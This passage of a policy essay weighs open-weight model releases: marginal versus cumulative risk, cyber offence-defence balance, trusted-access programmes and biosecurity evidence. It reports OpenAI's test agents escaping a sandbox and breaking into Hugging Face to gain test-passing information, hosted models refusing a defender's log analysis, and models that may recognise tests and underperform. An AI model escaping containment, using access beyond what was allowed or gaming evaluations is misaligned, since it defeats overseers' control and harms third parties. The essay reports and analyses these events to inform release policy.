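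Companies apply this reasoning to safeguards as well as to open weights. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, though some only implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the rival.

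Williams and colleagues doubt that such adjustments would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. The risk would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of open models without refusals, so the first two conditions probably hold for determined attackers who already use open models. The third is more doubtful, because two models with the same overall score may be good at different things, and a test that compares each new model with the last one won't measure what an attacker could do with both.

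### Many small increases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that successive releases can greatly increase total risk even if the marginal risk of each seems acceptable.

Suppose 1% of serious attacks succeed today, and a developer may publish a model if it raises that rate by no more than one percentage point over the best open model already available. Six new models come out each year, and each passes the test because it raises the rate by only half a point. After two years and 12 releases, 7% of attacks succeed. A single release that raised the rate from 1% to 7% would have failed the test, although the result is the same.

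If each of n releases adds d to the risk, the total increase is n × d, but a marginal test measures only d. Measuring risk against a fixed baseline avoids this problem. A rule that allowed no more than three percentage points above the original 1% would have blocked the seventh release.

Current tests can't reliably detect an increase of half a point. The worst-case version of gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests, and its developers considered the addition small. If the next developer used gpt-oss as the baseline and added as much again, the new model would score 6 to 10 points above R1. Test scores don't translate directly into risk, but the capabilities they are meant to measure can accumulate in the same way.

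Wallace and colleagues advise open-weight developers to also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could otherwise reach High or even "Critical" capability without any obvious jump. Transformer criticises release decisions based on "a moving target" and made without external oversight.

The developer of the 12th model can fairly reply that withholding it would prevent only the last half point. That is a good argument about one release, but a capability threshold applies to all releases, and one that allows each of the 12 also allows the whole rise from 1% to 7%.

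Williams and colleagues compare this to a man who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner could say the man would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

### The first release at a new level

Even if later releases face a low bar, the first developer to publish an open model with a new dangerous ability can't point to existing weights. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, was one of the first widely available text-to-image models. Users easily got around its filters, and pornographic images made with its offshoots, some resembling real people, soon spread across the internet.

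The developer of a later image model could truthfully say that people already had the means to make such pictures. Kapoor and colleagues accept that people would keep misusing the old models even if new ones had robust safeguards. But people had those means only because someone had already published an earlier model's weights, so the marginal-risk argument can excuse later releases but can't justify the earlier one.

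The argument that comparable weights are already public doesn't apply when an open model moves ahead of the others. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, so Z.ai could not have defended the release by saying that weights with equal hacking ability were already public. Even gpt-oss was clearly better than its open rivals at troubleshooting lab protocols.

People sometimes overreact to first releases. Brooks recalls that Meta's Llama 1 and DeepSeek R1 alarmed American legislators, but neither model led to a known catastrophe. That is a good reason to be sceptical of alarm about a new release, but not to dismiss a serious new ability that a developer finds in its own tests.

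### If others will publish anyway

A developer may also argue that comparable weights will soon be public, even if none are yet. If an American company holds back and a Chinese one publishes an equally capable model a few weeks later, the first company has given up the benefits of release for a short delay. Transformer reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with open models of similar capability, without presenting comparable evaluations. The public may therefore end up with a less carefully tested model than the one the cautious company withheld.

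This is a serious argument, but delaying a release can still prevent harm. The harm prevented is roughly the extra harm per month multiplied by the number of months before a rival publishes an equivalent model. If a release would lead to five more successful attacks a month and the rival publishes four months later, waiting until then prevents 20 attacks. If the rival needs only a week, waiting prevents about one. Defenders may also use the time to fix some of the flaws that attackers would have exploited.

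A prediction that others will publish comparable weights is weaker evidence than weights that people can already download. If a rival's model arrives late, performs worse than expected or never appears, the developer who published first is responsible for the whole increase in risk. Williams and colleagues point out that companies often know too little about a competitor's model to judge its capabilities or safeguards, even after its release. Companies know even less about a model that doesn't exist yet.

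Publishing a model's weights can also bring a rival's release forward, because other developers can train their own models on the published model's answers. Releases that people justify by pointing to a seemingly unstoppable trend may therefore be partly causing that trend.

Another objection is that two developers might both prefer to wait, yet both publish because each expects the other to. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and a moral one. It grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it when everyone's lives are at risk. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible company could end up setting the standard for the whole industry.

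These objections are stronger against a government or an industry agreement than against one company, which often can't affect what its competitors do. A government can set the same rule for every developer in its jurisdiction, although it would still have to consider developers abroad.

### Scaling scrutiny to the closed frontier

Some current proposals use marginal risk to decide how closely to examine a model, instead of treating it as permission to publish. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai. They recommend three levels of scrutiny, depending on how a model compares with the best closed ones:

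- An open model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.
- A model at about the same level should go through standardised tests, with shared safety guidance.
- A model well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance by the community and industry.

Although an open-weight developer helped write the framework, it says developers should treat an open model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Its reasons are largely the standard ones for a stricter open threshold. It also warns that small increases in risk can add up, and says developers should periodically review whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold.

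The three levels of scrutiny share a weakness with the marginal-risk argument, because the closed frontier keeps advancing. Open models usually trail closed ones by some months, so the strictest level would rarely apply, even if both became much more dangerous. A model that could help with a serious attack might also drop to a lower level when a closed lab builds a stronger one, even though it would be no safer than before.

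Tse and colleagues partly solve this with "red lines," outcomes they consider unacceptable whatever other developers do. If a model crosses one, its developer should suspend the release. But the developer has to detect this first, and simplified tests on a model well below the frontier could miss it. The tiered approach of Özcan and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because they base openness on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, and explicitly reject precedent as a reason to publish.

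## Do open weights help defenders more than attackers in computer security?

The marginal-risk argument is about what a release adds for attackers, but defenders can download the same weights. People who protect computer systems need many of the skills that others use to break into them. If defenders gain at least as much from an open model as attackers do, its hacking ability alone is a poor reason to keep it private. The July 2026 open letter made this argument in general terms. Hugging Face had provided a very good example a week earlier, when it used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

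### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had been testing its models in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models found a flaw in the sandbox, escaped, and targeted Hugging Face to find information that would help them pass the tests.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets, and this one made a server run the agents' code. The agents then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

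Hugging Face noticed because it already used language models to sort through its security alerts. To work out what the agents had done, its security team then wanted a language model to rebuild the timeline and identify the stolen credentials from a log of more than 17,000 entries, some of them decoys.

The team first tried hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Because the log was full of real attack commands, the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and the models refused much of the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With AI, the team finished work in hours that would usually take days.

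### What openness contributed

The most obvious benefit of using an open model was fewer refusals, but a hosted model with looser safeguards would also have analyzed the log. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and it passed its feedback on to the providers.

Privacy depended more directly on having the weights. The log contained references to credentials for Hugging Face's own systems, and running GLM-5.2 in-house kept both these and the attacker's data inside the company. With a hosted model, a customer dealing with a break-in has to trust any promise the provider makes to delete what it receives.

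Having the weights also meant that Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to start and that no provider could suspend its account halfway through. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one.

That advice is harder to follow for an organisation without Hugging Face's hardware. One reader of the disclosure asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, which fits on a single gaming graphics card, would be good enough for smaller victims. The cost of running large models holds back poorly funded defenders as well as poorly funded attackers, but attackers can avoid it by using stolen cloud accounts.

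The case for equal thresholds also depends on how capable the defender's model has to be. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of a hosted model from five months before the break-in, and reading a log is a less dangerous skill than building an attack. The incident is therefore good evidence for keeping models like GLM-5.2 public, but much weaker evidence for publishing a model so good at hacking that its developer would hesitate to release it.

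It also says little about what attackers gain from open weights, because the attackers here were OpenAI's own closed models.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, concluded instead that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue," and claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. This is an argument for loosening the safeguards on hosted models. If companies did so, open models would lose some of their appeal to defenders.

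### When publication helps defenders

The offence-defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same capability. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe analysed it for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argue that publishing does little harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway or could not use it. It does a lot of good if it leads more people to look for a solution, an effective solution exists, and that solution can spread easily to everyone who needs it.

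Software flaws often meet these conditions. Once someone reports a flaw, the software's maker can usually write a patch, and copying the patch takes almost no effort. Security researchers have therefore long published the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that this practice suits AI research, since some misuse exploits weaknesses in people or institutions, which nobody can patch.

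A model that is good at hacking is closer to the software case than most AI research is, because it does its damage largely through flaws that someone could fix. Researchers who find a software flaw normally tell the software's maker privately and wait 90 days before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, if that is sooner. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the programme that gave Mythos Preview to vetted defenders, describes this convention. But a developer who publishes a model's weights can't give the same notice about flaws that nobody has found yet, so attackers get the means to find them as soon as defenders do.

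### The race to install a fix

Defenders and attackers are then in a race. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) divides the defenders' side into detection, verification, coordination and the spread of the patch. Someone has to find the flaw, check that it is real, and tell the software's maintainers, who then have to write a fix for users to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack that works.

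The following example shows why a tool that speeds up both sides' search equally can still favour attackers. The numbers are invented except for the two weeks, which is the average time Anthropic reports for patching a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each side finds the flaw | 60 days | 1 day |
| Attacker builds a working attack | 60 days | 2 days |
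| Defenders check and report the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Maintainers write a patch | 14 days | 14 days |
| Users install it | 30 days | 30 days |
| Attack is ready | Day 120 | Day 3 |
| Users are protected | Day 111 | Day 52 |

AI lets the defenders finish 59 days sooner, but they go from finishing nine days before the attacker to finishing 49 days after. AI can also help check flaws and write patches, and many of Anthropic's partners use it to write patches. But even if checking and patching took only a day each, users would still be exposed for 30 days because they take so long to install the fix.

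Giving defenders a head start helps more. If defenders in the example had the model 49 days before attackers, the two sides would finish at the same time. With the two weeks that Z.ai gave its security partners before publishing GLM-5.3, users would still be exposed for 35 days.

The balance looks better for defenders over a longer period. Once everyone has patched a flaw, no attacker can use it, and developers can use the same models to check new code before they ship it. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but only after a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. A release could therefore do harm in its first year but good over ten years. That is a reason to publish the weights later, after people have fixed the worst flaws. A stricter threshold for open models does this by delaying the weights while the hosted model is available.

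### A growing queue of unpatched flaws

The best figures on how patching keeps pace with the discovery of flaws come from Anthropic (2026), which publishes a count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12%.

That share has risen since 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. But the number without a known patch roughly tripled over the same period, from 1,499 to 4,458.

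These numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, some reports are recent, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some are false alarms. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and several have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to write patches. Companies can patch their own code faster because they don't have to wait for anyone else. Customers of Claude Security, a hosted product that scans code and suggests fixes, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, even though Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview.

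Giving the volunteers another open model might not help, because many of them already have more reports than they can handle. They need people to check reports and write patches, or a model that does those jobs reliably.

### Systems that nobody patches

Attackers are certain to have the advantage over defenders when nobody maintains the software, because they can look for flaws that no one will patch. A factory controller or an old router, for example, may run code from a company that has closed or stopped supporting the product.

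Hugging Face says that most old code built into devices is closed-source, available only as machine code, and no longer maintained. Attackers used to have trouble reading such code, which gave its owners some protection, but AI is getting better at working out what the code does.

Hugging Face takes this as a reason to prefer open software, which a wider community can inspect and repair. That may be good advice for someone choosing a new system, but for devices already in use, the same point strengthens the case for caution about open weights. A hospital that can't patch an old scanner gains little from a model that finds the scanner's flaws, while an attacker can use those flaws to break in.

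The hospital still has some defences. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second check at login and thorough logs. The hospital could also disconnect the scanner from the rest of its network or replace it. All of this takes money and staff, and may take years.

### Can small open models do what Mythos did?

Supporters of open weights also argue that restricting the best models achieves little because cheap ones can already find serious software flaws. The best-known evidence comes from Aisle, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing such flaws.

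When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its examples included a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the founder of Aisle, gave the relevant pieces of code to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including the smaller version of gpt-oss. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only the larger gpt-oss explained it fully. Qwen3 32B described the code as safe.

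The main objection is that Fort did much of the work himself by picking out the right code. For FreeBSD, he also told the models that the function handled network data and identified the value that came from the incoming packet. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw." The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes the same objection and says that the models received hints about what to look for.

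A later test strengthened the objection. A reader had pointed out that the smaller gpt-oss still reported a flaw after FreeBSD had fixed it. Fort then showed six models the code before and after the fix, three times each. They flagged the faulty version all 18 times, but they also flagged the fixed version 12 times. A model that reports flaws in almost any code will find the real ones, but it will also overwhelm maintainers with false alarms.

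Fort's *System Over Model* answers part of the objection with a simple scanner that reads a program file by file. For each file, a model writes a summary, looks for flaws and reviews its own findings several times. Fort gave the scanner the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. With the larger gpt-oss, it found the flaw in all three runs and didn't report it in any of three runs on the fixed version.

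Fort then scanned FreeBSD's entire kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. After he and his AI tools reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising results, a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one new bug, and the project's security team began investigating a memory error that appears to be 26 years old. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on individual files cost less than $100 in total. The FreeBSD scan used GPT-5.4 nano, a hosted model from OpenAI. But both gpt-oss models could find the old memory error when Fort gave them the right file, so an open model might also have worked for the scan.

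In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep reports less encouraging results from a simpler method. It gave five models the whole OpenBSD file and asked them to find the vulnerability. The five included the best public models at the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none got it completely right in eight tries each. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, pointing to the right function every time but only once as its main finding.

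Fort thinks the system around a model matters more than the model, and Aisle's record supports him. The company has found more than 180 flaws in over 30 projects, using a range of models, including Anthropic's. Aisle sells such a system, so Fort has an interest in this conclusion, but other people have confirmed the flaws.

If models that are already public can find most flaws, as Fort's results suggest, another open model that is better at finding them would give little extra help to either attackers or defenders. Mythos seems to have had a larger lead in building attacks than in finding flaws. None of the cheap models came up with its trick of splitting the FreeBSD attack across 15 separate requests, though several suggested other methods, which Fort didn't test. Publishing a model that is good at building attacks could help attackers more than defenders.

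### Z.ai's scores and its list of flaws

Z.ai's results for its own models show a similar gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. These figures come from its model page, *GLM-5.3*.

| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards a full attack) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
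| ExploitGym (attacks completed within six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 is level with the best hosted models at finding flaws and well behind them at exploiting flaws, which seems good for defenders. But anyone could already download GLM-5.2, and compared with that model, GLM-5.3 mostly added skill at building attacks. It is only about seven points better at finding flaws, while its ExploitBench score more than doubled and it completed more than three times as many attacks.

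Defenders can use that skill too, because they build attacks to check that a flaw is real and to decide what to fix first. Baptista and Chen call this a standard part of defensive research. They also note that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's scores when the company announced them.

On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai published a list of flaws that it says its GLM models have found, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. By 18 August the list had 2,436 entries, 1,097 of them rated critical or high, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai had disclosed only 53 and was withholding the other 98%, as is normal before a patch, so outsiders could not yet check most of the claim.

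Experts did much of the work. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 56% of the entries, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 22%. The list is evidence that GLM models are useful to professionals, but it doesn't show that a small business could download one and secure its own systems.

The list is also weak evidence for publishing GLM-5.3's weights, because Z.ai first released it while still withholding them. Any flaws found with GLM-5.3 by then came from Z.ai or from partners with controlled access. Some of the other entries may have come from people using older GLM models that were already public.

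Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, according to Axios. A maintainer who accepts gets the benefit without running a model.

### Can trusted access do the same job?

Trusted access means giving vetted defenders a hosted model with fewer restrictions than the public gets. Project Glasswing is the largest example so far. In its first month, about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

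The total of 10,000 comes from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders can't yet check most of it. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws, and outside firms have confirmed 94% of the 6,376 open-source findings they reviewed. But outsiders still can't repeat the work with Mythos Preview, though they could with an open model.

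For software that many people use, trusted access provides most of the defensive benefit of open weights. Everyone who updates Firefox is safer because Mozilla had Mythos Preview, whether or not they could use the model themselves. Trusted access also gives defenders a head start over attackers, which an open release can't do unless trusted access comes first.

A head start for defenders is worth less if attackers find the same flaws with other models in the meantime. On a security mailing list, Jacob Bachmeyer advised people to treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because others who ask a similar question will get a similar answer. Lang (2026) quoted this advice and agreed with it in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. If Bachmeyer and Lang are right, withholding a model may hurt defenders more than it hinders attackers.

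The evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers is mixed. Unit 42 used AI to find 14,090 flaws in open-source software and compared them with public records. Only 85 matched, and most of those appeared in the records two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them. Unit 42 concludes that many organisations are scanning the same code, and thinks attackers probably are too. But 85 is 0.6% of the total, which could equally mean that people rarely find the same flaws. The true overlap may be higher, because other finders keep most of their discoveries private until someone writes a patch.

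Trusted access could also have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals. By May, Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Hugging Face's requests still triggered those safeguards in July. Such a programme helps only organisations that joined before an emergency, and they still have to send their logs to someone else's servers.

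### Who trusted access leaves out

Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other large American companies, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new members had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

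These are sensible priorities when places are scarce, but they exclude nearly everyone else. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, the 200 or so partners would be 0.2% of that group.

A small hospital outside the programme still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but it can't use Mythos Preview to check the booking system a local firm wrote for it, or to investigate a break-in. Open weights could help with both if the hospital or a local security firm can run them.

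Anthropic could admit many more organisations, but the risk grows with the number of members. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 approved organisations is a front for attackers or has a stolen account. There would probably be none among 200 members, but about 300 among 300,000. Anthropic could still monitor those 300 and cut them off, which it could not do with open weights. However, it would have to spot them among hundreds of thousands of defenders whose work looks much like an attack.

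Dependence on one company or government is harder to fix. After the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a power company in Brazil would be unwise to build its defences around a model that officials in another country can switch off. It could sign up with several providers in different countries, but any of them might refuse it or withdraw later, whereas an open-weight model on its own servers would keep working.

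This is the best reason for defenders to want open weights, and it would remain even with better vetting. But defenders don't need the weights of the most dangerous model for this. A company that loses access to the best hosted model needs a fallback that can read logs and find most flaws. GLM-5.2 read logs for Hugging Face, and its CyberGym score suggests that it can find many of those flaws.

A fallback like that may not be enough once attackers have much better models. The organisations that trusted access leaves out would then have a stronger claim to a better open model, but releasing one would also give it to any attackers who didn't already have it. Many of these organisations have few security staff and are slow to install patches, so they would probably get less use out of the weights than large companies, and would be easier targets for anyone using the weights to attack.

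## Does the defence argument carry over to biological weapons?

The argument that open weights help defenders works best for software, because anyone can copy a patch at almost no cost. Vaccines take much longer to deploy because they have to be designed, tested on people, manufactured and given to millions. Masks and other protective equipment work against many diseases, but somebody has to buy and store them before an outbreak.

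Amodei uses this difference to dispute the claim that broad access helps defenders. In Anthropic's July post, he worries that capable models could let people quickly use widely available materials to turn viruses into weapons, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case." His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up covid-19 vaccines.

He presents this as a worry that testing should settle. Warp Speed is evidence only about defence. Biological attacks are also slow to prepare, and they often fail. But attackers can prepare in secret for as long as they like, while researchers can't design a vaccine for a new disease until they know what it is.

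AI could still help defenders by shortening that response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vaccine takes one month to design and 11 months to test, manufacture and distribute. If the harm from an outbreak is proportional to the length of the response, a model that made design instant would reduce the damage from each attack by about 8%. That gain would disappear if the same model increased the number of successful attacks by about 9%. AI may also speed up testing and manufacture, but those steps also depend on factories, volunteers and regulators.

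### Controls on materials

The best reply to Amodei is that an attacker needs more than advice. They also need biological material, equipment and the skill to use them, and other people control some of these. Brooks relied partly on such controls when he argued in August 2025 that there was little evidence open models had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

The main control on synthetic DNA is screening. A supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins, and investigates the customer if something matches. When Brooks wrote, screening was mostly voluntary in the United States. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA and screens orders, complains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier who skips screening may win the order.

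On 5 November 2026, the White House tightened the rules for buying synthetic DNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, explains the change in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy any synthetic DNA, and any benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has verified, and report suspicious ones. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

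The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further criticisms from biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves older benchtop machines in use. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work.

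Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins also thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

Better screening makes every model safer, but it doesn't close the gap between the two thresholds, because it applies equally to someone who got advice from Claude and someone who got it from a downloaded model. In the earlier invented example, the hosted model gave attackers 20 person-months of help and the open model gave 1,200. If screening stopped 90% of the resulting projects, the help to the remaining projects would be 2 and 120 person-months, and the open model would still be 60 times as dangerous. A developer could reasonably raise both thresholds, but it could set them at the same level only if the controls were strong enough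 to make even the open model's risk tolerable.

The controls may also weaken as AI improves. Gammack warns that screening works well for threats that resemble known ones, but less well for the unfamiliar sequences that AI can help design. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND, an American research organisation, says no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop weapons, and recommends several layers of safeguards, including restrictions on access to the models.

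### The laboratory trial

Laboratory skill is harder to get than information. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise to do so. Amodei fears that AI will supply that expertise to "malicious (but otherwise average) people."

The best evidence on whether it can do so comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus, in an equipped laboratory but without an instructor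 or written protocols. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed it, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. AI seems to have helped with growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It helped less with a task that required choosing the right genetic material, because the models often gave wrong answers.

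After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The AI group also got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, which suggests that some participants might have finished if they had had more time.

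### Why the trial doesn't show that models are safe

The trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from AI when so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had sized it on the assumption that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only about 6% of each group did. At that rate, if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's commentary, says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

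The trial is evidence against the most alarming view, that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist in a couple of months. The trial probably overstates how far these novices could have got on their own, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and didn't ask anyone to complete a whole project. But a real attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and might have some training. The researchers say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

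The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous answers, so the AI group's access was closer to what an open model offers than to an ordinary account with a hosted product.

The trial's models were also older than those now available. CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out about four months after the trial ended. Anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable in general than most of those the participants used, although CAISI's comparison wasn't specific to biology.

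How much that matters depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked dexterity and experience, a better chatbot may not help much. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits that explanation because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. But SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Novices who failed because of bad advice would be more likely to succeed as models improve.

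Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time the companies had released newer models. If each trial takes this long, the evidence will always be about models that developers have already replaced. This delay is a problem for Brooks, who demands confident evidence before anyone restricts an open release.

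### What newer tests measure

Tests on a computer are quicker to run and give more worrying results. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's co-authors. A group led by Scale AI then compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks, none involving laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate.

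On SecureBio's virology test, novices with AI scored 28% and experts without it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves, about twice the novices' score, so novices may do better as they get used to AI or as the software becomes easier to use.

Computers can also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and programming, and finds that the leading ones match or exceed human experts. In the same study, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then successfully carried out a routine procedure. Few would-be attackers have such a robot, but a novice with access to one needs less manual skill.

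These results don't show that a novice could now complete a dangerous project. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the evidence for different stages of the work and finds that AI helps a great deal with information and substantially with design, but that the benefit for carrying out the whole process is low and uncertain. Newer models haven't always done better than older ones there, possibly because some models can recognise a test and may perform worse in it.

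### How developers rate their models

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their precautions without waiting for clear laboratory evidence. They did so because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the precautions for later models. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Anthropic protects Opus 4.8 on the basis that it could plausibly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 was still below its next threshold, which concerns help for experts and new kinds of weapon. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry.

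The non-profit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks that had both harmless and harmful uses. CAISI similarly found that it answers sensitive biology questions more readily than American models, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. Government testers have published much more about what open models can do in hacking than in biology.

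If SaferAI is right, GLM-5.2 is close to the level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards for a hosted model. The marginal-risk argument could then justify releasing another open model at that level, but not a clearly more capable one.

A developer that can't rule out a serious danger can switch on filters for dangerous biology in a hosted model and relax them if a later trial is reassuring. It can't do that with an open model, although it could filter the training data instead. The same inconclusive evidence can therefore justify releasing the hosted model and withholding the open one.

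Hosted safeguards should also work better against long biology projects than against quick requests. Suppose someone needs help 20 times over a year, and each session has a 5% chance of alerting the provider. The provider then has a 64% chance of noticing at least once. These numbers are invented, and a careful attacker could spread the questions over several accounts and services. But Anthropic did find the accounts behind its recent biology cases, and CBS News attributes this partly to Anthropic's control of the system that Claude runs on.

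### What biological defenders need

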